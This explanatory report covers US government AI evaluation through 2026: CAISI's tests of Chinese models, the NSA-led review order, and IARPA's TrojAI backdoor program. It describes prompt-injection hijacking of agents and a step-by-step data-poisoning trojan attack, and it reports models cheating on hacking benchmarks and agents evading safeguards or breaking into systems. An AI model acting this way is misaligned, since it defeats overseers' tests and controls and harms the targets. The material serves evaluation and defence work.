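The strategy does contain a good argument for asking how reliable AI systems are. It warns that advanced technologies "compress decision timescales", which leaves commanders less time to decide. If an AI system identifies an incoming aircraft as hostile and an officer has ten seconds to respond, she can't investigate why. She has to know beforehand how often the system makes mistakes and under what conditions. The White House instead presents the shorter timescales as a reason to move decisively to keep America's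 technological advantage.

An appendix updates the government's list of critical technologies, which now has 15 areas. Stan reports that one area, AI and autonomy, has 12 subfields, including perception, planning and reasoning, and robotics. The lists are not meant to be complete, so a missing subfield may still receive support. This applies to safety topics as well as to open-weight AI, whose omission Stan noted.

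## What has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested and published?

CAISI's most detailed publications since June 2025 are five evaluations of Chinese AI models. CAISI found that those models were months behind the best American ones, though the gap depended heavily on the subject. It has published much less about the American models it tests before release. Two of the 15 CAISI projects and publications counted at the end of this section are mainly about AI systems that do things nobody intended.

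### The seventeen taskings

According to NIST, CAISI received seventeen "taskings" under the AI Action Plan. NIST sorts them into six kinds, and the table pairs each kind with a request from the plan that seems to fit it.

| Kind of tasking | Likely example |
|---|---|
| AI security research | Help DARPA with research on interpretability, control and robustness |
| National security evaluations | Test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons |
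| Analysis of global AI competition | Publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models |
| Measurement science | Write guidelines for agencies that test their own AI |
| Coordination between agencies | Hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year |
| Voluntary standards | Work with industry on how to respond to AI incidents |

CAISI needed more people for this work, and in December 2025 it began looking for new employees, guest researchers and nonprofit partners, according to Executive Gov, a news site about federal contracting. Borrowing researchers may have been the quickest way to grow after NIST lost staff that year.

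### The evaluations of Chinese models

| Published | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | The best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind, but cheaper than a similar American model on most tests |
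| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well below the best American models |

For the first evaluation, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The performance gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

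With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

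Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results are a good reason for a company not to let a DeepSeek agent read its email, but they matter much less to a student who wants help with algebra and gives the model no access to anything.

CAISI also measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English.

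NIST called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on one of the two hacking benchmarks, which fits that description, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%. Kimi also beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. But few people were using Kimi a month after its release, when it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.

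### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks in five subjects, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
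| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Difficult science problems | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | No score | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
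| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

To turn such scores into one number, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing. The theory gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is then

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five subjects equal weight. It then put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten.

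DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 93%. CAISI estimated an eight-month lag because DeepSeek's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The estimated lag depends on which subjects are tested. DeepSeek scored well below Opus 4.6 on hacking, PortBench and abstract puzzles, but beat it on four of the five science and mathematics benchmarks, so a physics department might see no lag.

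In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. There are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it kept the PortBench tasks private, so a developer could not have trained a model on them. But outside researchers can't check a private benchmark for mistakes.

To compare costs, CAISI looked for American models that were about as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro and at most slightly more expensive per token (developers charge by the token, a fragment of text). Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. CAISI then used the developers' list prices to calculate what each model cost on the tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

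List prices alone don't show which model costs less to use, because total cost also depends on how many tokens a model needs to finish a job. DeepSeek charged $1.74 for a million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's price, but it charged less for output and for input it had already processed. CAISI's method leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which users also have to pay for.

The result reversed a main finding from September 2025, when CAISI reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. Lutnick had used the earlier report to declare that "American AI dominates", so the fact that CAISI then published a result favoring DeepSeek makes its other findings more credible.

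### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2 included no cost comparison but much more material on misuse and hijacking. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method. In the capability tests, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. It found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as well at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

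ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, Opus 4.8 earned 38.1%, and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. CAISI tested the American models without their outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so ordinary customers would get less help from them than the scores suggest.

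CAISI built a private test called HijackEval to measure whether attackers can hijack an AI agent. The agent works in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and the testers hide an attacker's instructions in one of these. They used four malicious tasks and 31 attacks anyone could find online. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, they picked the attack that had worked best in a separate trial, as a real attacker would. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

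CAISI then used software to invent new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. This part of the test covered only one malicious task, hidden in one place, so the ranking could change if more tasks and hiding places were tested.

CAISI began its misuse tests with 30 requests for help with obviously criminal hacking, first asked plainly and then with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks it was given, which involve building an attack without any stated criminal purpose. A criminal could therefore get the model's help by leaving out the reason for the request.

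GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how readily the model answers, not how useful it would be to a bioterrorist.

In the security and misuse tests, CAISI left the American models' outer safeguards on and added none to the Chinese models. This reflects what users get, since someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without a filter. But the American models in these tests were closed and the Chinese ones were open-weight, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a model's national origin from the effect of how it was released. Including an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would have helped separate the two. CAISI also warned that its results understate the danger of open-weight models, because users can alter a downloaded model to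 stop it refusing requests.

Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well behind the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 only for hacking ability. They published their findings four days before Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The timing mattered because a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copies.

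The institutes asked Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone gave it a way into the network. The simulated company in the test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company might be harder to attack. Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

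### Guidance, standards and partnerships

CAISI has also written guidance for other testers on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model its tasks and scores the answers. These tests are easy to repeat, but their results can depend on the tester's choice of prompt, tools and token budget, as the evaluations above show. For example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that its developer recommended.

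In early 2026, CAISI introduced the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST says the initiative aims to help people adopt AI agents with confidence and to ensure that agents act securely on their users' behalf and work with one another. For example, a shared standard might let a traveler's agent prove to an airline's agent that it has permission to change a booking, so the airline wouldn't have to rely on the agent's claim to represent the passenger.

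CAISI began two partnerships in March 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). It is working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential, which could help when a developer won't hand over its model and a tester won't reveal the questions. It is also working with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, on how to evaluate AI systems. The Wilson Center had found no public evidence that federal buyers used CAISI's results, and this second partnership could eventually change that.

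A third partnership, with Scale AI, produced a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half of the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67% correctly. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

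DualChem can show that a model has some knowledge of chemistry, but not how much the model adds to what a novice could find in a textbook. Researchers call this added help "uplift", and measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. On 24 November 2026, CAISI asked for comments on a NIST draft about how to measure uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" is short for super intelligence).

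NIST's larger research consortium, renamed in 2026, also resumed work. Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security and another that works with IARPA on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models. The consortium's earlier work is unclear because, as FedScoop noted, NIST had not shared records of the group's meetings or accomplishments.

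### The agreements with AI companies

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release testing and AI security research. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements brought the number of companies with publicly announced agreements to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed in 2024.

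The agreements also cover tests after release and work in classified facilities, Edwards reports, and experts from other agencies can take part through TRAINS. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. This lets testers see what a criminal could do with a model after defeating its safeguards, without first spending weeks trying to defeat them.

CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of unreleased models. It had published only three of the evaluations described above by that date, all of Chinese models. Outsiders could therefore read how easily an attacker could hijack DeepSeek's agents, but they had much less information about what CAISI had found in an unreleased American model or whether the developer had fixed it. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* does describe CAISI's security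 work with two of the companies.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST launched a separate testing program, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds. The program appears to belong to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not CAISI, since NIST describes the division as launching a "sequestered testbed" for researchers at about the same time.

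As with PortBench, keeping the data hidden stops developers from training their models on the answers. The new program makes such tests available to other researchers.

### How much of the work concerns unintended behavior?

The table sorts CAISI's projects and publications by main subject. It leaves out the company agreements, the consortium and the AI Technology Evaluation.

| Main subject | Projects and publications | Number |
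|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | The five evaluations | 5 |
| Security and misuse | Work with OpenAI and Anthropic, research on red-teaming competitions, AI Agent Standards Initiative, DualChem | 4 |
| Methods of measurement | Benchmark guidance, OpenMined, General Services Administration, uplift draft | 4 |
| Unintended behavior | Study of cheating, incident practices | 2 |

Unintended behavior therefore makes up about 13% of the list. The figure is rough, because the items differ greatly in size and CAISI may have studied the subject in unpublished tests of American models. But none of the five published evaluations tested whether a model would disobey its operator when no attacker was involved.

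For its December 2025 study of cheating, CAISI read records of models working on the 40 Cybench hacking challenges and looked for solutions that the testers had not intended. It found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the answer online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had, according to NIST. It found none for nine other models, including Anthropic's and DeepSeek's.

This is weak evidence that anyone could lose control of GPT-5, because the model used internet access it already had to reach the goal it was given. But cheating makes test scores unreliable, and an agent that takes such shortcuts in real use could do serious damage. For instance, an agent told to make a failing software test pass might delete the test.

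CAISI dealt with loss of control more directly in autumn 2026, when it joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing ten voluntary incident response practices for developers whose agents evade an operator's rules or safeguards during training or testing. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm the agent is contained before letting it resume work, and notify the government.

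Reacting quickly enough may be the hardest part. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that an agent's failure could unfold faster than people can respond, MeriTalk reported. If a developer relies on an engineer to notice an alert and stop the agent by hand, the engineer could be too late.

CAISI's formal mandate did not change during this work. In November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed Lutnick's six tasks. It replaced "AI" with "SI" but kept the focus on "demonstrable risks".

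## Who controls federal testing of frontier models since June 2026?

Since June 2026, the National Security Agency has had the final say on which frontier models are good enough at hacking to need special government review. President Trump gave it that power in Executive Order 14409, which does not mention CAISI. CAISI still tests models, but the administration restricted what it could publish, and by November 2026 its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Companies can choose whether to take part in the reviews.

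### CAISI's two directors in 2026

In April 2026, the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him after four days. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports instead that the Commerce Department picked his successor before Burns had finished onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing Burns had worked for Anthropic.

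Anthropic had refused the Defense Department unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview anyway, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Anthropic had given only about 40 organizations access to that model because of its hacking ability.

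Chris Fall, who replaced Burns as CAISI director, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

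### Executive Order 14409

In early May, the administration was weighing a stricter system, "pre-clearance" of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The version he signed on 2 June states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory license or preclearance.

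Order 14409 put three agencies in charge of creating a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for companies. They had 60 days, until 1 August.

| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps create the test and framework; its director decides which models are "covered frontier models" |
| Treasury Department | Helps create the test and framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
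| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps create the test and framework; directs the cyber defense of civilian agencies |
| National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser | Advise on the test and framework, and on the NSA director's decisions |
| NIST | Advises on the test and framework |

A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The government's review could therefore come well before the public launch. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview, officials could have examined the model before any of the 40 organizations received it.

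NIST has the weakest position of the agencies in the table. The NSA director does not have to consult it before deciding that a model is covered, even though NIST's CAISI has experience testing models.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the system as voluntary in form but substantial in what it builds. It also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release, which overlooks CAISI's earlier tests of unreleased models.

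The Treasury's clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, began work on 14 July. It coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and is separate from model testing, according to The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

### The export controls on Anthropic

Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's new models, Mythos and Fable, over concerns about their hacking ability. It lifted the controls about two weeks later.

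CAISI had little influence on these decisions. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on the technology and that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But the outcome depended mostly on a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent had also been the contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic.

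The episode makes the framework look less voluntary than it does on paper, because a developer that has seen the government restrict a competitor's model has a good reason to offer its own for review.

Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". By then, the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, so outsiders had only the company's account of what the researchers thought.

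### What did the publication stop cover?

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was restricting CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, responded on 26 June with a letter to Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been "directed to cease" publishing findings from its tests of frontier models, and asked the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

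The administration has not made the instruction public, so its scope has to be inferred from what CAISI published afterward. CAISI released its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the instruction did not block all evaluations. It also did not cover every result for American models, since the GLM-5.2 assessment includes hacking scores for Mythos Preview. The administration may have allowed CAISI to publish when the main subject was a Chinese model, or it may have relaxed the instruction after Budd's letter and tightened it again later.

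CAISI's stop on publishing model findings still seemed to be in force in November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, says CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking why. "Research" is probably too broad, because on 24 November CAISI asked for comments on NIST's draft about measuring uplift. The stop seems to apply to findings about particular models, while CAISI's work on testing methods continues to appear.

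### The confidential testing framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

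OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article based on Axios' reporting. However, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies had not seen the details of the final version before a White House briefing on 4 August. Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way, and noted that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join a program they could not read about.

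The framework was still confidential in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". His comments indicate that a review took place, but not whether the reviewers found anything wrong.

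The NSA may want more access than the order offers. The order's 30-day window applies only to covered models, but in late August a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA's deputy director did not identify the companies taking part.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, after companies reported that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the six companies promised outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks, but the accord seems to have no legal force.

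The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also agreed to try to stop their tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. These promises cover some of the autonomous behavior that Lutnick left out of CAISI's mandate. But the administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep them.

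Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. None of them comes from NIST. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the government should do about them. Its charter includes a review of how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force has no announced role in enforcing the accord.

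Two of its leaders have suggested going beyond voluntary promises. Scott Kupor, the personnel director, said the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims rather than rely on their reports. He described a system in which outside auditors report to a company's board while officials keep the power to check and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

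Clayton said on 17 October that the force was considering mandatory incident reporting. He gave the example of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through the State Department's website during testing (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so such a rule could conflict with his position.

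Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which was not named in the published account. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

### Should security agencies lead, and should they work in secret?

The best argument for giving the NSA a leading role is its expertise. Budd wanted CAISI to keep publishing, but he called the NSA's cybersecurity knowledge critical to judging how leading models could affect national security. NSA staff may know of software flaws that they cannot reveal to a university or a company. A test that uses such flaws could be more realistic than a public hacking challenge, but publishing it would help attackers.

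Secrecy can also protect developers, who might refuse to hand over an unreleased model if competitors could learn how it works. The order promises confidentiality and protection for intellectual property. Supporters of the White House's closer control of CAISI told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI would benefit from more prominence, because its tests had little effect on the decisions about Anthropic.

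These arguments justify hiding test questions and some results, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the rules. Publishing which agencies examine a model, how long they take and how a company can appeal would not teach anyone how to attack anything. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, which suggests that national security does not explain all of the secrecy.

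In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Merve Hickok (2026) did not object to the order's individual cybersecurity measures but criticized its lack of transparency and accountability. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

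Another objection is that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The paper also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so that a utility that is refused early access to a model could find out why.

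The proposal would probably catch technical errors, but it would provide less independence from the government. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and the NSA belongs to that department.

The classified test is also narrow, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful for making a biological weapon might never become a covered model. CAISI's tests include biology, which is a good reason to keep running them and to let officials outside the NSA see the results.

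### Bills that would give CAISI a legal basis

Three proposals would establish CAISI in law.

| Proposal | Effect on CAISI | Funding it would authorize | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.3952, from Senator Todd Young | Creates the center within NIST, with a research consortium and testbeds | Not specified in the published summary | Introduced 26 February 2026, with no further progress by 1 May |
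| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts its current work into law and orders a study of moving it out of NIST | $20 million | House Science Committee considered amendments in late June |
| Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Moves it elsewhere in the Commerce Department and has it license AI auditors | $100 million | Discussion draft, not introduced by July |

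Young's bill would keep testing and standards voluntary, according to Congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation. It would also extend NIST's authority to hire technical experts through 2035 and require audits of the new programs. The testbeds would close after seven years unless Congress renewed them.

The Great American AI Act would change the most. It would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Transformer reports that the draft lost most of its Democratic support, and almost all chance of passing in this Congress, because of a provision overriding state AI laws. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. Lawmakers also tried to add more money for CAISI to the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a House rule limited the amount to $20 million.

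Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the bill to let CAISI continue its current work "a little bit better". A legal basis would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center or change its duties, and might help the center recruit. The bill would not by itself return any decisions from the NSA to CAISI.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety testing. A move to the Defense Department would put CAISI under the same secretary as the NSA, which would leave the two agencies less free to disagree about a model.

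## What did DARPA and IARPA fund on robustness, assurance and hidden backdoors?

DARPA and IARPA have paid researchers to look for backdoors hidden in AI models, to defend models against inputs designed to fool them, and to prove what a model can do. The best documented effort is IARPA's TrojAI. Its researchers became good at spotting simple backdoors in fairly small models, but they found no reliable way to remove them. The Trump administration continued the programs it inherited with few visible changes.

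### How the programs work

At both agencies, a program manager chooses a technical problem and publishes a call for proposals. The agency then hires several teams, known as performers, to work on the problem separately. A program usually has two or more phases, and the agency can drop a team that misses its targets.

IARPA published the call for TrojAI in May 2019, and work began in 2020. A second phase, added in 2022, covered more kinds of AI and the repair of damaged models. IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four lead performers: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), and the research contractors Peraton and SRI International. Universities worked under them. NIST led the testing, with help from three other laboratories. A team "beat" an early round if its detector's error score fell below a set limit.

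| Program | Agency | Call for proposals | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | IARPA | 2019 | Does a finished model contain a backdoor? |
| GARD | DARPA | 2019 | How can a model resist inputs designed to fool it? |
| ANSR | DARPA | 2022 | Can logical rules make machine learning more dependable? |
| BENGAL | IARPA | 2023 | How do language models fail intelligence analysts? |
| AIQ | DARPA | 2024 | Can mathematics guarantee what a model can do? |
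| SABER | DARPA | 2025 | Which attacks work on AI in battlefield conditions? |
| CLARA | DARPA | 2026 | Can AI learn from data and still give checkable proofs? |

### How an attacker plants a trojan

"Trojan" is another name for a backdoor, which a chosen trigger in the input activates. IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)* gives the example of a model that reads traffic signs for a self-driving car. An attack on it could work like this:

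1. The attacker adds a yellow square to a few pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs.
2. The attacker slips these pictures into a large public collection of correctly labeled ones.
3. A developer trains a model on the collection. The model learns to recognize stop signs, but it also learns that a stop sign with a yellow square is a speed limit sign.
4. The developer tests the model on ordinary signs, and it passes.
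5. The attacker sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign, and the car drives through.

The trigger has to be rare, because the developer would notice the mistakes if many signs had yellow squares. It can still be an ordinary object. IARPA gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

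*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that succeeded after altering only 0.005% of the training data. Developers can't realistically check every example in a large training set, and many start from a model that someone else has trained. Buyers often can't see the training data either, so IARPA concentrated on inspecting finished models.

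### How NIST ran the tests

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the program and put trojans in about half. The first models classified pictures of traffic signs. Later rounds covered text, objects in photographs, malware and game-playing agents, and the program reached large language models in April 2024. The largest models had 9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

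In each round, teams could download some of the models, labeled to show which contained trojans, and use them to build a detector. NIST kept the test models on its own computers, ran each team's detector there without an internet connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. For most rounds, it also held back a third set of models to check whether a team was tuning its detector to the test models through repeated submissions.

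NIST made some triggers hard to find. It put trigger patches on other kinds of sign and labeled those images correctly, so the model had to learn the combination of patch and sign. Some triggers worked only in one position or one color. Others changed the color of the whole picture, like an Instagram filter.

The detector had to estimate the probability that each model contained a trojan. NIST first scored these estimates by cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) for each model, where p is the probability the detector gave to the right answer. If a detector gave a clean model a 90% probability of having a trojan, its penalty was 2.3. At 99.99%, the penalty was 9.2, although a user would have made the same mistake either way. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties.

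NIST later made AUC the main score. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more likely to be trojaned than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### How the detectors work

The teams developed two main kinds of detector. In *trigger inversion*, software tries to reconstruct the trigger. It takes clean pictures of stop signs, changes some pixels, and keeps the changes that push the model toward answering "speed limit". If one small patch changes the answer for nearly every picture, the model probably has a trojan, and the patch shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

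This search can take a lot of computing, because a model that recognizes 100 kinds of sign has 9,900 possible pairs of true and false answers. The method works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same, so it can miss a trigger such as a color filter over the whole picture.

Backdoor triggers are harder to find in text than in pictures because software can't change a word by a tiny amount. Researchers at Purdue University developed BAIT, a detector that looks for the response the attacker planted instead of the trigger. In one comparison, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while older methods adapted for language models averaged 0.61.

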